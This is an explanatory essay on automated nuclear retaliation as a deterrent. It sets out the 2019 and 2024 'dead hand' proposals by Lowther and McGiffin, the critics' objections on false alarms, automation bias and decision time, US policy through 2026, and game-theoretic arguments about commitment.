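# Automated nuclear retaliation as a deterrent: the arguments for and against

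## Nuclear deterrence, decapitation and what automated retaliation means

Automated nuclear retaliation is an arrangement in which a machine, once switched on, can order or launch a nuclear response without a further human decision. It is meant to deter an enemy who might otherwise hope to escape retaliation by killing the leaders who could order it, or by striking before they have time to decide. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, in the 1980s. In 2019 two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States might need one based on artificial intelligence. American policy still requires a human to take part in every decision to use nuclear weapons.

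### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an attack by threatening to inflict costs in return. Deterrence by denial, the other main kind, relies on making the attack unlikely to succeed. *Deterrence of Cyber Attacks and U.S. National Security* (Glaser, 2011) gives a condition that applies to any weapon: the threat works when the attacker's expected costs exceed its expected benefits. Expected costs depend partly on how much harm the defender could do and partly on how likely the defender is to do it, which strategists call the credibility of the threat. The attacker's estimate of that likelihood is the one that matters, because the threat has to influence the attacker's decision.

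Owning nuclear weapons does not by itself make retaliation likely. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even with ten thousand warheads, the Soviet Union would be mad to attack a country that had ten hydrogen bombs. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1959), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He put the chance of one bomber surviving an attack on that scale at about one in a million, even if the ten bombers were kept at separate sites in shelters that could withstand almost anything short of a direct hit. A state therefore has to count the weapons it would have left after a first strike. The ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack is called second-strike capability.

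Weapons have become much harder to destroy since then, mainly because submarines carry many of them. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) judged in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study required by Congress, that Russia could almost certainly not destroy a large portion of the US force unless it became dramatically better at finding submarines on patrol. If they are right, any weak point in American retaliation lies in the means of ordering it.

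### Decapitation

Decapitation is an attack meant to kill or isolate the people who can order retaliation. It targets nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures that detect an attack and carry orders to the forces. NC3 is a far smaller target than the arsenal it controls. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, estimated that between 1 and 5 percent of either superpower's weapons could incapacitate the other's command system, and thought 1 percent was probably enough. Fairly large numbers of individual weapons would survive such an attack without the organisations needed to manage them.

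Steinbruner traced the problem to two conflicting aims. In peacetime the main aim is negative control, which means that nobody can use a weapon without authorisation. But a force that kept its peacetime rules unchanged in a severe crisis could be defeated by losing its central command. Military organisations therefore also pursue positive control, the assurance that an order can be given and will take effect. Automated retaliation takes positive control about as far as it can go, and most objections to it concern negative control.

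Analysts disagree about how vulnerable American command is today. Steinbruner's percentages refer to the arsenals and command posts of the mid-1980s and should not be read as current. In *Loose Cannons*, Bruce Blair (2020), a former Minuteman missile officer who spent decades studying command systems, still wrote that second-strike retaliation "leans precariously on a vulnerable command system". Chambers and colleagues judged that a president was unlikely to come under pressure to launch before losing forces or command. They nonetheless made the survivability of NC3 one of their main recommendations, because a president who believed the system was fragile might order a strike early for fear of being unable to order one later.

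### Detect, decide, direct

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) divides a nuclear response into three steps. Satellites and radars detect a launch. The president decides how to respond, normally after conferring with advisers. The command system then directs the forces by sending an authentic order to the crews who will execute it.

In practice, the sequence is less orderly. Chambers and colleagues use similar phases, but in their account officials go back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing options, and the president can always decide not to launch.

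Distance and missile speed limit the time for all this. Lowther and McGiffin give a flight time of about 30 minutes for a land-based intercontinental missile and about 15 for a missile launched from a submarine. According to a 1975 RAND report posted by the National Security Archive (2019), a private organisation that publishes declassified records, American Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. In a 15-minute attack, that leaves about eight minutes to detect the attack, assess it and decide, if the missiles are to get away in time. Missiles in silos face this deadline because they cannot move. A submarine at sea can wait, but the people authorised to give it orders may not survive to do so.

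Machines already do much of the work of detecting threats and relaying messages. The two superpowers began automating parts of both in the 1960s. The dispute over automated retaliation is about the step in between, deciding whether to retaliate.

### When a threat of retaliation deters

A little algebra makes the stakes of that dispute clearer. Suppose an attacker gains G if it strikes and no retaliation follows, and loses L if retaliation comes. Count not attacking as zero. If the attacker puts the probability of retaliation at p, an attack is worth on average

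(1 − p)G − pL.

The attack is a losing bet when this is less than zero, which rearranges to

**p > G/(G + L).**

If the attacker would lose as much from retaliation as it would gain from the attack, p must exceed one half for deterrence to work. The threshold falls to one tenth if the loss would be nine times the gain, and to one hundredth if it would be ninety-nine times the gain. For almost any prize, the destruction of the attacker's own cities would be towards the high end of that range.

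Setting the value of not attacking at zero is a simplification that can fail badly in a crisis. The expected-value approach goes back to work at RAND, notably *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960), in which each superpower chooses between striking and waiting and has to guess whether the other is about to strike. Waiting then has its own expected loss, W, and the probability of retaliation needed to deter an attack becomes (G + W)/(G + L). With G at 1 and L at 99, a W of 24 raises this threshold from 1 percent to 25 percent. Once W reaches L, even certain retaliation no longer deters. An adversary is therefore harder to deter if it thinks war is coming anyway or fears that the other side's machine may fire by mistake.

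Leaders do not do these sums. Chambers and colleagues warn that under extreme time pressure an adversary is likely to rely at least as much on mental shortcuts and biases as on calculation. The inequality is still useful because it shows that p is the variable a proposed system is supposed to change.

Three things have to go right for retaliation to happen. Enough weapons must survive and reach their targets (probability s). Someone with the authority to order their use must survive, and the order must get through (c, given s). And that person must be willing to give it (w, given the other two). So

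p = s × c × w.

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a second-strike force. Four of them belong to s: surviving the attack, reaching enemy territory, penetrating the defences and destroying the target. The remaining wartime hurdle, to "make and communicate the decision to retaliate", contains both c and w. Separating them is useful because an enemy can attack c with missiles but can only gamble on w.

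Automation is supposed to raise c and w. It would raise c because the machine could retaliate without a living president, though its sensors and links would still have to survive. It would raise w because a leader whose country is already in ruins may see no point in killing millions more, but a machine would launch anyway. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security, reports the rationalist argument that a clearly announced automatic response would give an enemy less reason to test the defender's intentions.

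If, to use invented figures, s is 0.9, c is 0.5 and w is 0.8, then p is 0.36. A flawless machine would raise c and w to 1, but p would rise only to 0.9 because the machine adds no weapons. Whether that increase adds any deterrence depends on the attacker's threshold. An attacker who is deterred by any probability of retaliation above 1 percent would hold back with or without the machine, while one who needs a probability of 50 percent would hold back only with it. All of this assumes that the attacker knows about the machine and believes it would work.

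### What counts as automated retaliation

Several existing practices look like automated retaliation, and writers treat them as the same thing. Most can be told apart by who or what makes the final decision and by what evidence triggers the response. That evidence may be a warning of missiles in flight, actual nuclear detonations, or silence from the leadership.

| Practice | Who or what makes the final decision | What sets it off |
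|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | The national leader | Sensor warning, before any warhead lands |
| Launch under attack | The national leader | The same in official US usage; confirmation of an attack in a narrower one |
| Riding out an attack | The national leader or a successor | Detonations, and an assessment of the damage |
| Predelegation | A subordinate commander | Circumstances stated in advance, such as an attack and loss of contact |
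| Decision aid | The national leader, with software to help | Any of the three |
| Dead man's switch | A device | Silence: the operator's signal or grip fails |
| Doomsday machine | A device | A programmed sign of attack |
| Automated retaliation | A machine | Warning, detonations, silence or a combination |

Launch on warning leaves the decision to a person, but it is the most common source of confusion about automated retaliation because it is fast and sensors start the process. In the American procedure, as War on the Rocks describes it, the president and advisers join an emergency conference when sensor data shows a threat with medium or high confidence. The president hears the options and decides whether to launch.

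The term "launch under attack" is also used inconsistently. According to the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff during the Cold War defined both it and launch on warning as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. Blair described a narrower sense, in which commanders had to wait for confirmation of an attack, though not for evidence of massive destruction. Russian experts commonly take the phrase to mean a strike after detonations. Chambers and colleagues replaced both terms with "employ before destruction". They add that successive administrations have kept the option without relying on it for deterrence.

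Riding out an attack means letting the warheads land and responding afterwards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes that current policy allows a president to do this, and that the military would still be able to respond, though the loss of life would be terrible. Riding out an attack gives the leader better evidence, since detonations are harder to mistake than radar tracks, but it also exposes the leader to decapitation.

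Predelegation addresses the danger of decapitation by giving subordinates authority in advance to act in stated circumstances. In 1950 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the US bomber force, reached a private understanding with the general who held the atomic bombs that LeMay's command could take them if a nuclear attack cut off the president and the air force's alternate headquarters. LeMay later said he doubted he would have retaliated if Washington had been the only target hit, but that he would not have waited for half the country to be destroyed. A general could make that distinction during an attack, while a machine could make it only if someone had programmed it to do so beforehand.

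A decision aid is meant to inform the leader, for example by combining sensor data or matching the attack to a prepared option, but it leaves the choice to the leader. Lowther and McGiffin thought artificial intelligence was perhaps best suited to this kind of assistance, but their fourth option went further. The president would decide on responses beforehand, and the system would detect the attack, choose among those responses and direct the forces. Their later War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, describes a system with a manual mode and an automatic mode. In the manual mode, the president directs the forces. Only the automatic mode, in which the system executes the president's chosen options, is automated retaliation.

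A dead man's switch acts when its operator stops acting, as when it applies the brakes on a train. The US Strategic Air Command fitted bombers with a version that, once armed, would detonate the nuclear weapons on board if the aircraft fell below a set height. One form of automated retaliation would be a switch that launched missiles when the leadership stopped communicating. Another would be a machine that responded to radar warning while the president was still alive and unharmed. Lowther and McGiffin stressed that their system would differ from a dead man's switch because it would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

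Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, imagined the doomsday machine as a thought experiment. It was a computer wired to a stockpile of hydrogen bombs and programmed to set them all off on a signal of enemy attack, covering the planet in fallout. The answer to the first question is the same for this machine as for automated retaliation, and the answer to the second may be too. But Kahn's device would kill everyone, including its owners, and would go off even if they tried to stop it, whereas automated retaliation would send ordinary nuclear forces against chosen targets, and its designers could include an off switch.

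In automated retaliation, people choose the response, set the trigger condition (the inputs that must be present before the system acts) and switch the system on, but no one assesses the particular attack under way before the system responds.

### The officer and the red light

If an officer in a bunker has standing orders to turn a launch key whenever a red light comes on, a person physically starts the missiles, but the launch may not be a human decision.

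That depends on what turns on the light. If the president turns it on by pressing a button, the president has made the decision, and the officer is in much the same position as any missile crew that receives a valid order. If a computer turns it on based on sensor readings, nobody has considered whether the attack is real or whether to answer it. This is automated retaliation even though an officer passes on the order, because the definition covers a machine that orders a launch as well as one that performs it.

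The officer might refuse, and an attacker might count on it, so w stays below 1. But being able to disobey does not give the officer authority to decide. If the orders instead allowed the officer to telephone a radar station and withhold the launch if the answer was doubtful, the officer would make the final decision under predelegated authority, and the light would become a decision aid.

A president with two minutes to decide, one recommended option and no information beyond the screen displaying it has full authority to refuse but almost no basis for doing so. This is still a human decision by the definition used here, but it is not very different from the case of the officer and the light, and the phrase "human in the loop" describes both equally well.

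## The American proposal of 2019, its 2024 revision and the replies

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both taught nuclear deterrence for the US Air Force, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* in August 2019. The Air Force's Air University also carried it on its website. Lowther and McGiffin worried that a command system designed in the Cold War, when Soviet missiles had a long way to fly, would be too slow for the weapons Russia and China were building. They used the term "attack-time compression" for the shrinking time leaders have to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send the orders.

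### The argument of 2019

Set out in steps, Lowther and McGiffin argued roughly as follows:

1. Deterrence works only if an adversary believes that it cannot prevent American retaliation, whether by surprise, by destroying the forces or by cutting off their command.
2. To sustain that belief, American leaders must be able to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces in time.
3. New Russian and Chinese weapons are shrinking the time available, and may soon leave too little for any president.
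4. The new land-based missile and air-launched cruise missile that the United States plans to buy do not give that time back.
5. The other ways out all have serious drawbacks.
6. A system based on artificial intelligence, working from responses that the president has approved beforehand, could act fast enough.
7. Therefore the United States may need to develop such a system.

The word "may" is in the original article, which ends with the statement that whether America built the system, chose another option or took another path was "not our primary concern". Its main purpose was to convince readers that decision time was shrinking and that nobody had a plan for it. Most critics nevertheless treated it as a case for the machine, with good reason given its title.

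Lowther and McGiffin also had doubts about the technology. They noted that nobody can practise nuclear war over and over, the way a program masters the game of Go. They wrote that artificial intelligence was no panacea and that its failures were numerous. They expected a decision aid to ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree". If they are right, such an aid does not solve the problem they describe, and their argument leads to a machine that makes the decision itself.

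### The three other options

One alternative was a more robust second strike, which would let the country absorb an unexpected attack before deciding what to do. Lowther and McGiffin suggested putting land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in the existing silos. This would have radically changed a modernisation plan expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. They conceded that such a force might deter an attack, but objected that it meant accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike, the possible loss of the leadership, and damage to the arsenal and NC3.

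It is odd to count those deaths against this option alone, because automated retaliation would not stop the warheads from landing. The deaths are a reason to prefer the machine only if it would make the attack less likely. Lowther and McGiffin also described this option without mentioning the missile submarines that the United States already keeps at sea.

They next considered preemption. The United States would improve its intelligence on enemy preparations and adopt a policy that allowed the president to strike first based on that intelligence. Lowther and McGiffin called this antithetical to American values, but thought it might be more acceptable than the destruction of American society.

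The remaining alternative was to put the adversary in equal danger. The United States would place missiles near Russian or Chinese borders and coasts, and put its new nuclear cruise missile on ships and submarines as well as bombers. Moscow and Beijing would then have as little time to respond to an attack as Washington, and might agree to limits. Lowther and McGiffin believed that such pressure had produced the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which the United States had left two weeks before their article appeared. They acknowledged that the plan would fail if one power, perhaps China, refused to negotiate.

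Preemption and equal danger would both give Russia and China reason to expect a first strike, and an adversary that expects one is harder to deter. The article discusses this problem only briefly.

### What changed in 2024

Lowther and McGiffin returned to the subject in War on the Rocks in March 2024, by which time both worked at the National Institute for Deterrence Studies. They dropped the "may" from their earlier proposal. They pointed out that China had begun an unprecedented expansion of its arsenal, that Russia had invaded Ukraine, made nuclear threats and suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty, and that North Korea was building many more weapons, while the United States had not added any warheads.

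This argument is largely about the number of enemy weapons and shows little about the time available to respond. A larger arsenal does not make an attack arrive sooner, although Lowther and McGiffin reasonably say that a greater variety of weapons makes an attack harder to deal with quickly.

The 2019 proposal already called for the president to approve responses in advance, and the 2024 version explains how. After the election, in peacetime, the president would review a range of possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the option closest to that earlier choice. In a nuclear crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and inform the adversary of the change. The system would then authorise the matching response without consulting the president.

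The peacetime meeting addresses a weakness. According to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear command exercises, so a president would face the decision without having practised it. But the meeting would be just as useful to a president who never switched on the automatic mode. Lowther and McGiffin conceded that it might seem implausible for a president to choose responses in advance, but replied that nobody could know without trying.

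They also ruled out general artificial intelligence, which they had mentioned in 2019 as harder to build. They modeled their system on a Naval Postgraduate School design for autonomous vessels, in which artificial intelligence helps interpret sensor data while people plan the top-level decisions beforehand. Several different algorithms would have to agree before the system passed on an assessment. Lowther and McGiffin concluded that their approach "avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority".

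Using a fixed rule addresses the fear of a machine with aims of its own, the subject of many of the jokes about the 2019 article. It does much less to address the fear of a false alarm. If nobody checks, a fixed rule acting on a mistaken input could start a war as surely as a more intelligent program could.

The system's purpose also changed. In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin stressed how different it would be from Perimeter, but in 2024 they wrote that an American dead hand would serve a similar purpose. As they understood it, Perimeter deterred attacks on the Soviet leadership and let Soviet leaders ride out a first strike, confident that retaliation would follow even if they died. Such a system must survive the attack but need not be fast, so the shortage of time supports only part of their 2024 proposal.

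### How much time the new weapons take away

Lowther and McGiffin give some figures for a missile's flight time and others for the president's decision time. They put the flight time at 30 minutes for a land-based ballistic missile and 15 for a submarine-launched one. For a hypersonic cruise missile, a powered missile that flies at five times the speed of sound or more, they quote a flight time of six minutes from Rich Moore, an engineer at RAND. Later in the article, however, they write that a president may have at most six minutes to decide. A missile that arrives in six minutes would leave less time than that for the decision, because detecting the missile and sending the order also take time. In 2024 they wrote that the president would have less than ten minutes.

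If about seven minutes are reserved for launching the Minuteman missiles, an attack that arrives in 30 minutes leaves 23 for detection, assessment and a decision, and one that arrives in 15 leaves eight. If detection and assessment take two of those eight minutes, the president has six to decide. The shortest decision time in the 2019 article is therefore about the same as a submarine attack has allowed since the Cold War.

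A hypersonic cruise missile launched from off the coast could reach Washington in six minutes, but not the Minuteman silos. At Mach 5 and high altitude it covers about 1.5 kilometres a second, or 540 kilometres in six minutes, and the silos lie farther than that from any coast. A six-minute attack would therefore endanger the people who give the orders, but not the missiles. If an attack could reach the silos that quickly, even a machine that ordered a launch at the instant the enemy fired would be a minute too late to save the missiles.

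Such a short flight does not require a hypersonic weapon either. Over a short distance D, a ballistic missile on the path that needs the least energy coasts for about √(2D/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 540 kilometres this is roughly five and a half minutes, and the powered part of the flight adds about a minute. The flight is short mainly because the launcher is close, and submarines could get that close long before anyone built hypersonic missiles.

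The most detailed reply to the claim about time was *Whither Skynet?* (2019), which Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, published in War on the Rocks less than a month after the original article. He went through the new Russian weapons one by one, beginning with Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle that is launched on a ballistic missile and then manoeuvres as it glides through the atmosphere. He pointed out that over a long distance it is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile and so gives leaders more time. They might not know where the vehicles would land, but they would probably know how many were coming.

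Lowther and McGiffin's own figures support him. They put the speed of glide vehicles at nearly Mach 20, or about 6 kilometres a second. At a constant Mach 20, a glider would take about 28 minutes to travel 10,000 kilometres, nearly the same as the 30 minutes they give for a ballistic missile. A real glider would take longer because air resistance slows it down.

Detection matters as well as flight time, because sensors may pick up some weapons much later than others. The table gives rough estimates for an attack on the United States, assuming that the glider flies at a height of 50 kilometres and the slow cruise missile at 100 metres.

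| Weapon | Distance flown | Flight time | Chance of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based ballistic missile | 10,000 km | About 30 minutes | Satellites at launch; radar from about 10 minutes before it reaches the radar site |
| Glide vehicle | 10,000 km | 28 minutes or more | Satellites at launch; radar from 2 to 5 minutes before it reaches the site |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | 540 km | 6 minutes | Coastal radar for most of the flight if it stays high |
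| Subsonic cruise missile | 540 km | About 36 minutes | Satellites may miss the launch; ground radar from about 2½ minutes before it reaches the site |

The radar estimates follow from the curvature of the earth. A radar on the ground can detect an object at height h out to a distance of about √(2Rh), where R is the earth's radius. That distance is almost 4,000 kilometres for a ballistic warhead 1,200 kilometres up, near the top of its arc. It is about 800 kilometres for the glider and only 36 kilometres for the low cruise missile.

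The United States normally confirms a satellite warning with radar, since two kinds of sensor are unlikely to make the same mistake. Satellites would still detect a glider's rocket at launch, but radar would confirm the attack several minutes later than it would for a ballistic missile. The president would have as much time as before but would rely on satellites alone for more of it. Better tracking sensors would help with this, while a machine that decided faster would only act before the radar confirmation arrived.

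O'Brien agreed that Washington was vulnerable to cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast, because the missiles are hard to detect by radar and can take roundabout routes. But he said the problem had existed for decades. During the Cold War the Soviet Union could have used dozens of attack submarines in this way, and the United States had responded by dispersing its leaders among fixed and mobile sites. The army had also tried to extend radar coverage with JLENS, a failed programme that put radars on tethered balloons.

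Automation helps little here. If the sensors miss a cruise missile, a machine that depends on them will miss it too, however quickly it decides. It could respond to the explosion, or to the loss of communications that followed, but by then there would be no flight time left to save.

O'Brien was less troubled by two other Russian projects. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range, could attack ports and coastal cities but not Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the home of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. He thought it unlikely to get close enough to Washington to threaten the leadership. Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, would be hard to detect, much as other cruise missiles are. He thought Russia wanted weapons like these mainly to get past American missile defences, as President Putin had openly said.

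His case is strongest against the claim that each new weapon leaves leaders less time, and weaker against the threat of a combined attack. Lowther and McGiffin had suggested that stealthy cruise missiles might first destroy important parts of NC3, leaving a surviving president to deal with a larger attack over damaged links. That scenario is also old, but that is no reason to dismiss it.

Part of the premise holds, since leaders in Washington could be dead or out of contact after a few minutes' warning or none, and radar would confirm some attacks later than before. Lowther and McGiffin's larger claim was that the United States might soon be unable to respond in time, meaning before an attack destroys its forces or the ability to give them orders. Among the forces, only missiles in silos and bombers on the ground would have to be used within minutes, because submarines at sea can wait for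 an order as long as someone is left to send it.

### Other objections and the reception

Two weeks after the proposal appeared, *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) reported on it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that a country with a secure second-strike capability could "probably absorb some of these variations in speed", because it could always retaliate. Horowitz thus accepts that attacks may be getting faster but denies that the American response has to keep pace. His objection damages the proposal more than any correction to the flight times would, provided that the command system also survives.

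Horowitz also asked how anyone would train the system. No country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so the system's designers would have to rely on simulated attacks. Lowther and McGiffin gave a partial answer in 2024, saying that existing sensors collected abundant data for training algorithms on narrow tasks, such as recognising the heat of a missile launch. Countries test missiles often enough for that to be plausible. But there are still no real examples from which an algorithm could learn to tell whether a launch is the start of a nuclear war.

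Field's other concern was automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine even when there is reason to doubt it. He describes a study in which pilots said they would not believe an automatic engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator, they did believe it, and afterwards told the researchers they had seen confirming evidence when there had been none. The same bias could also affect the manual mode, in which a president under extreme pressure would see the option that the system had matched to the attack.

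The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published a short reply, *Bad Idea*, at the end of 2019. The reply accepted that the diagnosis of shrinking time "may be correct" but rejected the remedy, mainly because people had caught false alarms that a machine might have acted on. It also cited a test in which Amazon's face-recognition software had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs. Amazon answered that the testers had used a confidence threshold of 80 percent, when it recommended 95 percent for police work. Software from 2019 is a poor guide to what current systems can do, but it is still worth asking, as CSIS did, what level of confidence would be high enough to launch nuclear weapons.

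O'Brien also argued that Go players can see every piece on the board, whereas an adversary in a crisis has every reason to feed false data to American sensors. Once fighting starts, the adversary may also destroy the sensors and the links that carry their data. He doubted that a machine would cope with this better than people, and thought it might do far worse.

O'Brien did want automation at an earlier stage, in the analysis of intelligence. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographs of the same ship unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the two until January 1963, after the missile crisis. During the crisis, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade the island. If software had connected such reports within hours, the commanders would have known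 that they were planning to attack an island with nuclear warheads on it. O'Brien concluded that artificial intelligence should help people to decide but should never make the decision.

CSIS noted that senior officers had also expressed scepticism, including Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. His job was to speed up the military's use of artificial intelligence, so a general dislike of the technology is unlikely to explain his view.

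After retiring, Shanahan returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He still held that only people should decide whether to launch, and thought that the risks of faster decisions or less human involvement would probably outweigh the benefits. But he regarded automated launch authority as a well-understood danger that governments could prohibit fairly easily. He was more concerned about artificial intelligence in the systems around NC3. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many ordinary intelligence networks feed into them or could. An error in one of these networks might influence a president's decision without anyone realising that the error came from a machine.

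Shanahan also described a development that would strengthen the argument about time. If artificial intelligence made it possible to find and track submarines and mobile missiles reliably, a state could no longer be sure of retaliating after an attack, and would have more reason to strike first. Horowitz's confidence would then be unfounded. Shanahan presented this as a possible danger and did not claim that any state could do it yet.

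Opinion outside the armed forces seems to have stayed hostile to the broader idea of using artificial intelligence in nuclear weapons systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports a search of works published since 2022 that found mostly negative sentiment. This evidence is thin because a chatbot did the search and the count excluded articles by or about the US military.

### American policy in late 2026

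US officials have repeatedly promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In a joint paper submitted to the United Nations in 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. President Biden and President Xi reached a non-binding understanding in November 2024 that artificial intelligence must not replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the commander of US Strategic Command, told senators that artificial intelligence would speed up decisions but remain subordinate to human authority.

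The written rules have become less explicit. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a memorandum on artificial intelligence that Biden had signed in 2024. The White House also rescinded guidance issued with the 2024 memorandum, which had told agencies not to remove the human from decisions to use nuclear weapons. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though it requires respect for the chain of command and calls for a classified annex. Rescinding the guidance removed one of the clearest written prohibitions on automated retaliation but did not authorize it.

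The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its general policy on autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The deadline fell at the beginning of September, but on 16 September Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 version as current policy. That version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not clearly define them.

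The work the Pentagon is known to be doing concerns detection. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes plans by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit to combine data from satellites, radars and other sources. It also describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks. Human operators still interpret the warnings.

Congress may write a firmer rule. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid using artificial intelligence or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not adopt a separate proposal to ban artificial intelligence from nuclear targeting. The bill could still change in October, when the Center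 for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include such limits.

The draft ban would plainly rule out a machine that chose to launch on its own judgement. It is less clear whether it would cover Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, because they could say that the president had made the decision in peacetime and the machine was only carrying it out. The answer would depend on whether matching an incoming attack to a stored response, and authorising that response, counts as a decision to launch.

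## Commitment: making a threat one would not want to carry out

Lowther and McGiffin wanted the president to tell the adversary whenever the system went into automatic mode. The announcement would not speed up a launch, so it is useful only if it changes what the adversary expects to happen after an attack. Strategists had worked out why it might about sixty years earlier. A leader who survives an attack may still have no reason to retaliate, even with plenty of time to decide, and an attacker who realises this may not fear retaliation.

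### A game with two moves

Suppose an attacker chooses whether to strike and, if it does, the defender chooses whether to retaliate. The table gives invented payoffs, counting peace as zero. As in the earlier calculation, an attacker that strikes gains 1 if the defender does nothing and loses 99 if the defender retaliates.

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker holds back | 0 | 0 |
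| The attacker strikes and the defender does nothing | 1 | −100 |
| The attacker strikes and the defender retaliates | −99 | −101 |

The defender loses nearly everything in the attack. Retaliation recovers none of it and makes things slightly worse. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) gives reasons why retaliation might do further harm: it would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's economic recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to end the human race.

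A rational defender that has been attacked does nothing, because it prefers −100 to the −101 it would get by retaliating. A rational attacker foresees this and strikes, because striking gains it 1 and peace gains it zero. The defender's willingness to retaliate (w) is therefore zero, and so is the probability of retaliation, however many weapons survive.

The defender can announce beforehand that it will retaliate. If the attacker believed this, it would hold back, and neither side would then have any reason to change its plan. But the defender's plan is to retaliate if attacked, and once attacked it would not choose to do so. Game theorists usually reject such plans because they require a plan to be the best choice at every point in the game, including points the players hope never to reach.

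If the defender has a device that launches its missiles whenever the attacker strikes, the middle row of the table disappears. The attacker now gets −99 if it strikes and zero if it doesn't, so it holds back. Giving up the option not to retaliate improves the defender's result from −100 to zero, and the defender never suffers the extra loss from retaliating because the device never fires.

This argument depends on the defender losing by retaliating, and the assumed loss is very small, only 1. If the defender would gain even slightly, it would retaliate without a device. It might gain if retaliation could destroy forces the attacker had kept in reserve, or if the defender's leaders wanted revenge badly enough. The game also assumes that the attacker knows the defender's payoffs. If the attacker were unsure of them, the earlier inequality would apply, and any chance of retaliation above 1 percent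 would deter it.

### Schelling on giving up options

The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of reasoning famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that in bargaining, the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who knows this has to expect a fight. Kavka credits Schelling with several such paradoxes, including that someone who wants to deter others may benefit from having fewer options or less information.

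Another paradox comes from *Arms and Influence* (1966), where Schelling wrote that being "fully rational, cool headed, and in control", or having a reputation for it, is not always an advantage in deterring others. The political scientist Frank Zagare (2023) quotes this line as evidence that the theory is inconsistent, because it assumes that states are rational but makes deterrence depend on the belief that one of them would retaliate irrationally. He adds that a theorist can draw almost any conclusion from an inconsistent theory, including opposite policies on the spread of nuclear weapons.

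Zagare's criticism applies to a bare threat, but has less force against one backed by a commitment device. In a game that includes the device, it is rational for the defender to install it and for the attacker to hold back. Neither has to act irrationally, because the device removes the defender's choice about whether to retaliate after an attack.

Many of the commitments Schelling discussed only make backing down a worse option. A government can stake its reputation on a threat, for example. If the loss of reputation lowers the defender's payoff from doing nothing after an attack by 2, to −102, retaliation at −101 becomes the better choice. Schelling thought the small American garrison in West Berlin worked similarly. It could not have stopped the Soviet army, but the United States could hardly have stayed out of a war in which those soldiers had died.

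These methods work because a government expects to keep dealing with other countries afterwards. A country that has lost its cities would gain little from a reputation, and an attacker planning to destroy it knows that. Discussions of all-out nuclear war therefore turn to the more extreme kind of commitment, in which a state hands the decision over to someone or something else. Kavka uses the term "retaliation-agents" for people known to be eager to punish an offence and for machines programmed to retaliate automatically.

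In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) compare switching on an automated launch system to throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

In a game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel helps a driver only if the other driver sees it happen and still has time to swerve. Schelling argued that the advantage often goes to the side that leaves the other with the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision, a phrase he borrowed from accident law. A secret commitment therefore deters nobody, and one made too late leaves neither side able to avoid the collision.

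### Kahn's test of a deterrent

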